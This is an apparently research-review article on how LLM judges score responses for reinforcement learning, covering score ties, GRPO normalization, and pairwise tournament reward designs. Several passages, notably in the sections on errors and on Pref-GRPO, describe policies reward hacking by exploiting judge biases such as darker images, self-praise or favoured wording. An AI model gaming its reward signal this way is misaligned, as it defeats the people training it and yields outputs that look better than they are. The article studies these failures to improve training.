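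The benefit looks smaller when the scores are compared with human-checked reference scores, which is a more informative test. For the 70B judge, the *TrustJudge* score was closer to the reference than the printed score was in 51.8% of cases on a five-point scale and 54.5% on a 100-point scale. For a 3B Llama judge on the five-point scale, it was closer in 45.4% of cases, so the printed score did better.

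Wang, Song and colleagues also used the finer scores to choose preferred and rejected responses for training Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model won 24.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, compared with 20.9% for a model trained with five-point ratings. After a correction for response length, the gap narrowed to 20.5% versus 19.1%, so much of the advantage may come from longer responses.

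### Probabilities and activations compared

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested several of these fixes on the same judges. The printed ratings varied from run to run. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

On the five-point scale, the 70B Llama judge scored the preferred response strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%, largely because of ties. Llama tied on 42.5% of pairs and was right on 87% of the rest. InternLM tied on 69% and was right on only 55% of the rest. When its scores differ, Llama can evidently tell many responses apart, while InternLM is close to guessing.

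The study then compared printed ratings from 1 to 10 with three alternatives: the weighted mean, the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response is good, and a linear probe. These are average accuracies over ten benchmarks, with ties in the printed ratings broken at random:

| Judge | Printed rating | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
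| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted mean helped three judges by four to six points and hurt the other two, Prometheus and Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to write evaluations, didn't follow the instruction to answer with a bare number or a "yes", so its probabilities were useless. Qwen3 14B's failure is more worrying, because it couldn't have been predicted from its printed ratings. In a separate test, the judges scored responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and the study compared the resulting rankings with those of GPT-5-Mini. Llama's rank correlation rose from 0.30 with printed ratings to 0.45 with the weighted mean. Qwen3 14B's fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so its weighted means tended slightly to reverse GPT-5-Mini's order. A probe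 on the same model reached 0.46.

Other work finds useful information in activations. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains linear probes on small models to predict a large model's scores, because the small models' written evaluations fall well short of the large model's. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they score news summaries. Probes that used a few dozen internal features usually agreed with experts better than the models' own scores did.

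A probe has an advantage in such comparisons, though. Haldar and colleagues trained theirs on expert ratings, so it could learn what the experts valued, while the judge had only its prompt. Better agreement with the experts shows that the activations contain information relevant to quality, but not that the judge had already computed the experts' rating without outputting it.

### Ties between rubric scores

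Rubrics produce ties in a different way. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judge marks each one true or false. The score is the weighted share of criteria the response meets, so four equally weighted criteria allow only five possible scores.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each true-or-false mark with a margin, the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Suppose the criteria are that an explanation is correct and that it is clear. The judge gives "true" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 for response A, and 0.98 and 0.70 for response B. With true-or-false marks, both responses score 1. Averaging the margins gives A a score of (0.96 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.93 and B a score of (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.68. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows a probability for each criterion.

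*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps the true-or-false marks but combines them into a score differently, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two responses that earn the same points by meeting different criteria can then receive different scores, but responses that meet exactly the same criteria remain tied.

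Jiang and colleagues used pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks to check whether their margins break ties correctly. As a control, they replaced the judge's probabilities with random ones.

| | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ties broken correctly by the judge's probabilities | 98 of 140 | 68 of 115 |
| Ties broken correctly by random probabilities | 63 of 140 | 67 of 115 |
| Correct verdicts that the judge's probabilities preserved | 305 of 312 | 234 of 255 |
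| Wrong verdicts that the judge's probabilities corrected | 5 of 36 | 13 of 74 |

The probabilities clearly helped on InfoBench, but on IFBench they broke ties only about as well as random numbers did. Jiang and colleagues argue that the probabilities still beat the random control on IFBench, because random probabilities also overturned about half of the verdicts that had been correct. But a developer without probabilities would toss a coin only for the tied pairs and leave the other verdicts alone. Compared with that approach, using the probabilities raises overall accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6% on InfoBench and from 70.4% to 70.9% on IFBench, where the gain amounts to two or three pairs out of 444.

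### Finer output is not finer discrimination

Breaking ties improves accuracy only if the finer scores track quality. When InternLM2.5 moved from a five-point to a ten-point scale, its ties fell by half, to 33.8% of pairs. The share it got right rose from 16.9% to 34.3%, but the share it got wrong rose about as much, from 14.1% to 31.9%. Counting each tie as half right, its accuracy stayed at 51%. The 70B Llama judge improved from 71% to 75% on the ten-point scale because it could tell apart some responses that it had scored equally on the five-point scale.

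Even with a good judge, very small differences in mean score are uninformative. Wang, Zhang and Choi looked at pairs whose means rounded to the same whole number on the 99-point scale. GPT-4o's unrounded means identified the better response in 53% of these pairs on RewardBench and 48% on MT-Bench, which is about chance. These estimates are rough because there were few such pairs (roughly 45 on MT-Bench). Still, a gap of less than a point on that scale is probably noise, and software that sorts responses by their means will rank one above the other anyway.

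Recalibrating scores afterwards cannot make them better at distinguishing responses. A function that preserves the order of the scores keeps the same winner and leaves ties as ties, and Landesberg notes that best-of-n selection depends on that order, not on absolute calibration. Recalibration is still useful for other purposes, such as making a score of 0.8 correspond to an 80% chance that the response is good.

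The argument applies only to a function of the final score, because changing the value of each grade before taking the mean can change the winner. Suppose a judge is certain that one response deserves a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 5. Their means are 4.0 and 3.8. If a 5 is worth 6 points instead, the second response's mean rises to 4.2 and it wins. Ranking by weighted mean therefore depends on how much better a 5 is than a 4, which the probabilities don't determine.

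## How crowded scores mislead reinforcement learning

If a gap of a hundredth of a point between two scores is noise, best-of-n selection in effect picks at random between two similar responses, and the user loses almost nothing. But GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so the same gap can change the policy as much as a gap thirty times larger.

Compare two groups of four responses:

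| Scores | Standard deviation | Score minus mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.007 | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.21 | −0.3, 0, 0, 0.3 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

When a judge gives the responses in a group nearly the same score, the small gaps between them may be pure noise. The policy still gets as strong an update as it would from a group in which the judge scored one response as clearly good and another as clearly bad.

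*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that multiplying all the scores in any group by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, as adding a constant does. It also proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group of a given size, unless all the scores are equal. (In both rows above, the total is 4.) The paper then takes a group of eight in which seven responses tie and the eighth scores one step higher. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35, as if the eighth were the only correct answer to a maths problem. A judge that gives seven 85s and one 86 produces this pattern, whereas eight 85s would produce no update.

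Training software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This weakens the effect only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

### Quality and error in the same score

The reward that the algorithm receives is a mixture:

r_i = f_i + e_i

where f_i is the true quality of response i and e_i is the judge's error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use this split to analyse GRPO. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variances add up:

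Var(r) = Var(f) + Var(e)

Dividing by the standard deviation of r rescales both parts equally, so the share of the variation that reflects quality remains Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e)). The table shows what happens as the responses become more alike while the standard deviation of the judge's error stays at 0.02. The calculations use normal distributions for both quality and error.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Share of variance due to quality | Pairs in the right order | Typical advantage without division | Typical advantage with division |
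|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% | 97% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 75% | 0.028 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 6% | 58% | 0.021 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the judge orders pairs only slightly better than chance, but the division keeps the updates at full size. Without the division, the updates would be about a tenth as large as in the top row. The judge's error would keep them from shrinking to zero.

Training tends to move a policy down this table, because GRPO makes the responses that the judge prefers more likely, so later samples resemble each other more. Li and colleagues counted how many distinct answers a model gave when asked the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 5.28 before GRPO to 2.08 afterwards, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama it fell from 2.95 to 2.31. Some of the judge's error may shrink too, because the judge makes some of the same mistakes on similar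 responses. But a judge that scores the same response 8 on one run and 7 on the next will still do so however similar the responses are.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The effect on the policy depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose each of 10,000 groups pushes an image generator one step towards darker or lighter pictures. If the direction is random, most of the steps cancel, and the generator typically ends up about 100 steps from where it started. If the judge favours the darker picture in 55% of groups, the generator ends up about 1,000 steps in the darker direction.

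Random error therefore mostly wastes updates. It can slow training or make it unstable, but it gives the policy nothing to exploit, because no trait of a response reliably earns extra reward. Only consistent bias leads to reward hacking. A scalar reward model repeats its mistake whenever it scores the same response, but the policy can exploit that mistake only if it is associated with a trait that the policy can produce more often.

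The division makes a small bias more dangerous late in training. While the pictures in a group still differ a lot in quality, a bonus of 0.01 for darkness rarely changes which one scores highest. Once they are equally good, darkness may decide the order, and the division turns that 0.01 into a full-size advantage.

One result complicates the claim that random error is only wasteful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on completely random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on newer problems. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. When given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them,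 while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. Another explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthened habits Qwen already had. Researchers haven't settled the question, but neither explanation involves the policy exploiting a judge.

A consistent bias doesn't always lead to hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and trained policies against it. On both datasets, the policies learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and towards self-praise. But a bias towards a certain tone produced no hacking on one dataset, and a bias towards certain formatting produced none on the other. A policy has to produce the favoured trait at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* makes this point about weak policies. It also notes that in one study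 Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

The best-known account of crowded scores in GRPO is *Pref-GRPO*, in which Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator made eight pictures for each prompt, and a pointwise judge scored them. The pictures darkened when UnifiedReward was the judge, and training failed sooner with another judge, HPSv2. Under HPSv2, colours became over-saturated and quality began to collapse at around step 160, although the scores kept rising. HPSv2's scores within each group were also more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why training with it failed sooner.

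They call the underlying problem an illusory advantage. Writing Δr_i for a picture's score minus the group mean and σ_r for the group's standard deviation, the advantage is Δr_i / σ_r. The factor 1/σ_r can be moved outside the gradient, the direction and size of the update to the policy:

gradient = (1/σ_r) × (gradient computed from the undivided differences Δr_i)

From this they conclude that the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ_r, which is true only if the differences between scores stay the same size. When scores crowd together, the differences shrink along with σ_r, so the update stays about the same size even when there is little left to learn. Amplification alone can't explain why the pictures became dark, because random fluctuations would have made some pictures darker and others lighter. UnifiedReward must have consistently scored darker pictures higher, and dividing by σ_r magnified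 that bias.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates, using a second judge, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare every pair of pictures in the group. As a control, they also converted the original UnifiedReward scores to win rates by checking which picture in each pair scored higher. UniGenBench (their own benchmark) and GenEval both test whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. The last column comes from a separate model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture.

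| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Direct comparison did best on every measure. On UniGenBench, its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1). The pictures also kept the original generator's style instead of turning dark. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

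Wang and colleagues conclude from the control that switching to relative rewards is the key to stabilising training. Even with the same judge, the switch substantially reduced the darkening. But it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. Most of the measured improvement came from the new judge and its direct comparisons.

The evidence on hacking comes mostly from looking at the images. The aesthetic model scored the original generator below both the one trained on HPSv2, which produced over-saturated colours, and the one whose images had become darker. The automatic measures evidently missed faults that people could see, so we can't use them to tell how much hacking the win rates prevented.

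It is also unclear why win rates help, since they too discard the size of the gaps between scores. The two groups at the start of this section have the same ranking, so converting their scores to win rates gives them identical rewards. Wang and colleagues count the wide spread of win rates as a strength, but any ranking without ties, even a random one, produces that spread.

Win rates may help by limiting the advantage of an outlier. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the best picture gets 1.53. If unusually dark pictures sometimes received unusually high scores, this limit would have slowed the drift.

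Wang and colleagues also tested random error by reversing 10% of the comparisons during training. The UniGenBench result fell from 69.5 to 67.9 and the GenEval result from 70.5 to 70.1. Both were still well above the results for UnifiedReward scores. This fits the view that random error reduces progress somewhat but does not cause hacking. Reversing comparisons at random does not test the effect of a bias that pushes them all the same way.

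### Training without the division

If the division inflates noise, the simplest remedy is to leave it out, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. Wang and colleagues doubt that smaller advantages would be enough, because these would only slow the policy's movement towards whatever the judge wrongly prefers. Li and colleagues tested the idea on text by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a scalar reward model to score eight responses to each.

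| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 creative writing, win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per question | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The pointwise judge stayed the same, so this gain came entirely from the optimiser. However, GPT-4o picked the winners on both benchmarks, and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals just overlap. Leaving out the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which can act like a change in the learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would help separate the two effects, because it rescales every group by the same amount. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* recommends this for noisy rewards, since a group whose scores differ by no more than the noise then gets small advantages.

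On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, Li and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. The arithmetic in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* suggests why. When a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, its standard deviation is always between 0.35 and 0.53. The division can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5, compared with 30 in the example with scores of 0.84 to 0.86.

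The case for dividing by the standard deviation is also strongest when rewards are exact. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that advantages of a consistent size keep training steady. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a more precise reason. They show that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation limits how sharply the training objective can curve for a given prompt. Dividing by it therefore produces smaller steps where the curve may be sharp and larger steps where it is flat. In their experiments on maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned better with this division than without it, and better than with a single divisor for all prompts. At 7 billion parameters, they found no significant difference. Their theory assumes that every reward is correct, so it doesn't cover cases where a low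 standard deviation means the judge is guessing.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can do serious damage when rewards are sparse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents on long tasks that they rarely completed, and added a small reward for making good predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, the small reward was the main thing that still varied, so the division scaled it up to the size of a normal reward. Training collapsed with the division, but not when the algorithm only subtracted the mean.

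Even so, leaving out the division can't correct a biased judge. The standard deviation is always positive, so dividing by it never turns a penalty into a reward. If the judge scores a bad response above the group average, the policy will move towards it with or without the division. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge to check the results and found that policies trained with Dr. GRPO still hacked the reward model. Advantages with the wrong sign also became more common during training. They reduced the problem by giving less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

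### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Without the division, crowded scores cause the opposite problem. A policy can learn very slowly, even from a judge that ranks every pair of responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's responses to one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate judge can still have a reward variance close to zero.

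Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. This is because small score differences produce small gradients, and they show that these gradients can't grow quickly enough during training to compensate. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while a judge that gets nearly every pair wrong can produce rapid improvement because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

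To test the theory, they let a strong reward model stand in for true quality and trained weaker models to imitate its preferences. They also made a compressed version of the true reward by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserved every ranking. These are some of the rewards they used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
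|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained on responses from other sources | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models raised true quality faster than the true reward did. Over longer training, the imperfect models stopped helping sooner, and true quality sometimes fell as the policy began to hack them. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the deliberately compressed one probably affects them strongly.

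High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but that reward model was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise as much.

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, and this would have cancelled their factor of 0.001 almost completely, because multiplying a group's scores by a constant multiplies their standard deviation by the same amount. The division therefore helps when a judge ranks responses well but gives them similar scores, and hurts when the scores are similar because the judge can't distinguish between the responses. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 could come from either judge. Rating the responses again would help to show which, because their order tends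 to change if the gaps are random and persist if they are real, although it would also persist if the gaps came from a consistent bias.

Another option is to skip crowded groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three algorithms treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) go further and keep only the prompts with the highest reward variance at each step. They found that prompts with almost no variance still produced sizeable updates with hardly any useful information, and that filtering them out improved performance in planning, maths, web navigation and coding.

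Those tasks mostly have outcomes that a program can check, so high variance usually means that some attempts succeeded and others failed. When the reward is a judge's score, the same filter could select the wrong groups. If the judge gives dark pictures higher scores, a group with one very dark picture and seven ordinary ones could have high variance, and the filter would keep it.

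## Turning comparisons into rewards

When a judge gives eight similar responses nearly the same score, a developer can ask it to compare them instead. In Landesberg's matched-pair audit, direct comparison found the better response in more than three quarters of the pairs that separate ratings had wrongly tied. The developer then has to choose which responses to compare and how to turn the results into rewards.

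### Choosing the pairs

The most thorough design, used in Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of responses and uses each response's win rate as its reward. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120.

Comparing each response with one shared reference from outside the group, such as a stronger model's answer, requires far fewer comparisons. Eight responses need eight comparisons, or seven if the reference is a randomly chosen member of the group. The writing system Writing-Zero introduced the random-member version, and *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopted it.

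Comparing every response with a single reference loses detail, even if the judge never makes a mistake, when it outputs only "better" or "worse". If the reference is the fourth best of the eight, three responses beat it, but the verdicts don't show which of the three is best. Averaged over all possible references, the seven comparisons put only half of the 28 pairs in order. A quarter of the time, the reference is the best or the worst in the group, and the other seven all get the same verdict. Jia and colleagues recover some of the detail by grading each comparison. Their judge lists criteria on which the two responses differ and marks each from −2 to 2. The weighted average becomes the reward, so two responses that both beat the reference can receive different rewards.

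A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven matches. With a random draw, good responses can go out early. Even if the judge is always right, the second-best response has a three-in-seven chance of meeting the best one before the final. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by seeding the draw. The policy writes one of the eight responses with its sampling randomness turned off, and the judge compares the other seven with it. These comparisons give a provisional ranking, and the top seed then meets the bottom seed in the first round. Seeding adds seven comparisons, for a total of 14. *ArenaRL* ranks responses that go out in the same round by their average scores across all matches.

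*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* uses the design that needs the fewest comparisons, splitting the group of eight responses into four random pairs. Each response is compared with only one other, so the second best loses if it is paired with the best.

Cancelling position bias takes a second call for each comparison, with the order reversed. For a group of eight, the totals are:

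| Design | Comparisons | Judge calls with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4 | 8 |
| Random group member as reference | 7 | 14 |
| Shared outside reference | 8 | 16 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 |
| Every pair | 28 | 56 |

Rating eight responses separately takes eight calls. When comparing a pair, Zhang and colleagues have the judge score both responses in each order and add up each response's scores, while Jia and colleagues accept a winner only if both orders agree and otherwise record "Same". Making one call per pair, with the order chosen at random, halves the number of calls. The judge still favours one position, but both responses are equally likely to occupy it, so the bias becomes random error. For eight responses, a full round robin with random order takes no more calls than a seeded knockout with both orders.

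### A reference that always wins

An outside reference doesn't work if the policy's responses always beat it or always lose to it. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *QUEST* while training agents that search the web and write research reports.

Xie and colleagues first had a judge rate each report separately, marking it 0, 0.5 or 1 on a list of criteria. The overall score was roughly 1 in about half of cases, which made good and poor reports very hard to tell apart. They suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare each report with.

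They then gave the judge a reference report from a stronger teacher model and asked whether the policy's report won, tied or lost. Early in training the policy was much weaker than the teacher, so the judge answered "lose" nearly every time. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same, whether zeros or ones. Even if the policy's reports beat the teacher's 2% of the time, all eight reports would lose in 85% of groups.

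The design they adopted keeps a reference but drops the win, tie or lose verdict. The judge reads both reports and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. With J as the weighted total for a report, the comparison score is:

score = J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

A score of 0.5 means that the candidate matches the reference. Scores of 0.5 or more earn a reward of 1. The next three bands down, each 0.025 wide, earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and scores below 0.425 earn 0. A report earns 0.75 or more if its total is at least about 90% of the reference's, and nothing if it is below about 74%. Two reports that both lose to the reference can now earn different rewards.

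The bands stop very small score differences from affecting training, although a separate reward for accurate citations can still separate reports in the same band. They also cap the reward, so once the policy regularly matches the reference, most of its reports will earn a 1 again. Xie and colleagues describe the two failed designs as preliminary attempts and give no results for policies trained on each design, so it is unclear how much the final version improved training.

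### How well a knockout replaces a round robin

Zhang and colleagues developed their tournaments for agents that plan trips and do online research. They first examined how noisy separate ratings were. For one example query, the spread of scores across a group of responses was comparable to how much each response's score changed when the judge rated it again. The spread across the group already includes the judge's noise, so if the two were exactly equal, none of the spread would reflect quality. A single query can't show how common this is, but the result is consistent with a judge scoring similar responses.

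Their tournament judge reads two complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning and the tool calls. The policy's reward depends only on the final ranking:

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

where the best of N responses has rank 0. They trained an agent with each of five designs, using groups of eight, and compared its travel plans with those of strong commercial models. Two of the designs are new here. In a Swiss tournament, responses with equal records play each other for a fixed number of rounds, and in double elimination a response goes out after its second defeat.

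| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Reference from the group | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the full round robin with half the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe this as nearly equivalent accuracy in estimating advantages, but the table measures the trained agents' performance, not how often each design ranked responses correctly. With 250 test queries, a win rate of about a third has a standard error of roughly three points, so the seeded knockout's advantage over double elimination could be chance. The differences between the knockout and the round robin were larger on some tasks. The knockout did better on searches for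 nearby places (69.9% against 66.3%) but was more than six points worse on route planning.

The main experiments used the seeded knockout, with groups of 16 for travel and writing and groups of eight for research. They compared it with GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO, both using the same judge model to rate each response separately.

| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GSPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
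| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research, share of valid answers | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Research, win rate among valid answers | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

These differences are very large, but what the judge read changed along with the format of its judgement. The tournament judge read the whole attempt, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the final answer. This matters most for research, where agents often filled their context window before they finished, because only a judge that reads every search can penalise wasteful ones. The GRPO agent's 25.2% is also based on just 17 valid answers.

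Qwen3-Max, the judge used to train the agents, also evaluated the travel plans and research answers, along with Claude Sonnet 4. The automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. The objection about tool calls applies less to the writing result, where the lead over GRPO is still 6.7 points.

### Changing only how the judge observes quality

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,560 prompts, each with its own three to five criteria. For each criterion, a judge compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses, and a tie counts as half a win. The results form a matrix of win rates with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. In one example, the policy wrote eight love poems, and two of them had a win rate of 0.929 for poetic craft (6.5 wins out of 7) because they tied with each other and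 beat the other six.

The next step gives each criterion a weight. Criteria get more weight if they separate the responses widely and don't duplicate other criteria, and the method then blends in fixed weights for importance. The best and worst results in each column define an ideal response and its opposite. The quality reward is:

reward = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the response's distance from the ideal and D⁻ is its distance from the opposite. A response close to the ideal gets a reward near 1.

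The key control fills the same matrix with separate ratings and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The table includes this control, two simpler rewards, and DAPO, the best baseline that uses separate ratings.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix of comparisons | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |
| Matrix of separate ratings | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 |
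| DAPO with separate ratings | 68.22 | 33.45 | 61.07 | 61.63 | 56.09 |
| GRPO with plain win rates | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| GRPO with separate ratings | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |

With ratings, the matrix beat DAPO by 1.77 points. Replacing the ratings with comparisons added another 5.16, so most of the improvement came from having the judge compare responses rather than from the formula.

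The benefit varied widely across benchmarks, though. Comparisons added 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard v2, but less than two on each of the others. Using plain win rates as rewards improved on GRPO with separate ratings by almost 20 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.4 on WildBench. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard report win rates from pairwise comparisons, whereas WritingBench rates responses separately. The same Qwen model also served as the judge in training and on all four benchmarks. Some of the gain may therefore reflect this judge's preferences in pairwise comparisons, which don't necessarily favor better responses.

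Other designs that compared every pair did less well. Shen and colleagues adapted ArenaRL to use a full round robin and got an average of 58.62. Taking a weighted average of the win rates in the matrix, without the distances, gave 59.83, below the 61.79 from plain win rates, which need only one overall comparison per pair. A knockout with random draws averaged 57.82, about the same as the matrix of separate ratings. The way a developer combines comparisons can evidently remove more than half of their benefit.

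Jia and colleagues also kept their criteria fixed while changing the format, this time using a random group member as the reference for comparisons. A large in-house model averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks after training with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with separate ratings and 71.3 with comparisons. About half of the advantage over separate ratings came from JudgeMark-v2, and comparisons did slightly worse on EQ-Bench.

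Their method did less well when another group used it. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a much smaller judge. On writing, the model scored 56.4, against 56.5 when trained with separate ratings on criteria tailored to each prompt. On role-play, it scored 58.6, against 60.0 with separate ratings and 60.9 before training. The weaker judge or the tasks could explain the poorer results.

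### The bill for comparison

Counting calls understates the cost, because a judge has to read two responses in each comparison. Shen and colleagues report the totals for their training runs:

| Method | Calls per group | Judge tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, one call per pair and criterion | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |
| Matrix, one call per pair | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
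| Plain win rates | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.79 |
| Separate ratings (DAPO) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |

Comparing every pair once took 3.5 times as many calls as rating each response, and seven to eight times as many tokens. Asking about all the criteria in a single call saved three quarters of the matrix's tokens and lost only 0.79 points. The table doesn't show how well separate ratings could do with the same number of tokens, for example by averaging seven ratings of each response.

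Comparing each response with even a single reference can take a lot of compute when the judge is large. Jia and colleagues ran their judge on 128 GPUs, and scoring still took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses did. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with separate ratings of each response.

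### What a win rate leaves out

Since a group's average win rate is always one half, win rates don't measure absolute progress. They are also unsuitable for applying a fixed quality cutoff, which requires a fixed reference. Xie and colleagues, for instance, also use their comparison score to select example reports for supervised training, keeping those that score at least 0.475.

Win rates are also coarse. Without ties, a win rate in a group of G responses moves in steps of 1/(G − 1), so it can take only eight values in a group of eight. Larger groups allow finer steps. With ArenaRL, the travel agent's win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. But larger groups also give the policy more chances to produce a good plan, and ArenaRL attributes the gain to this.

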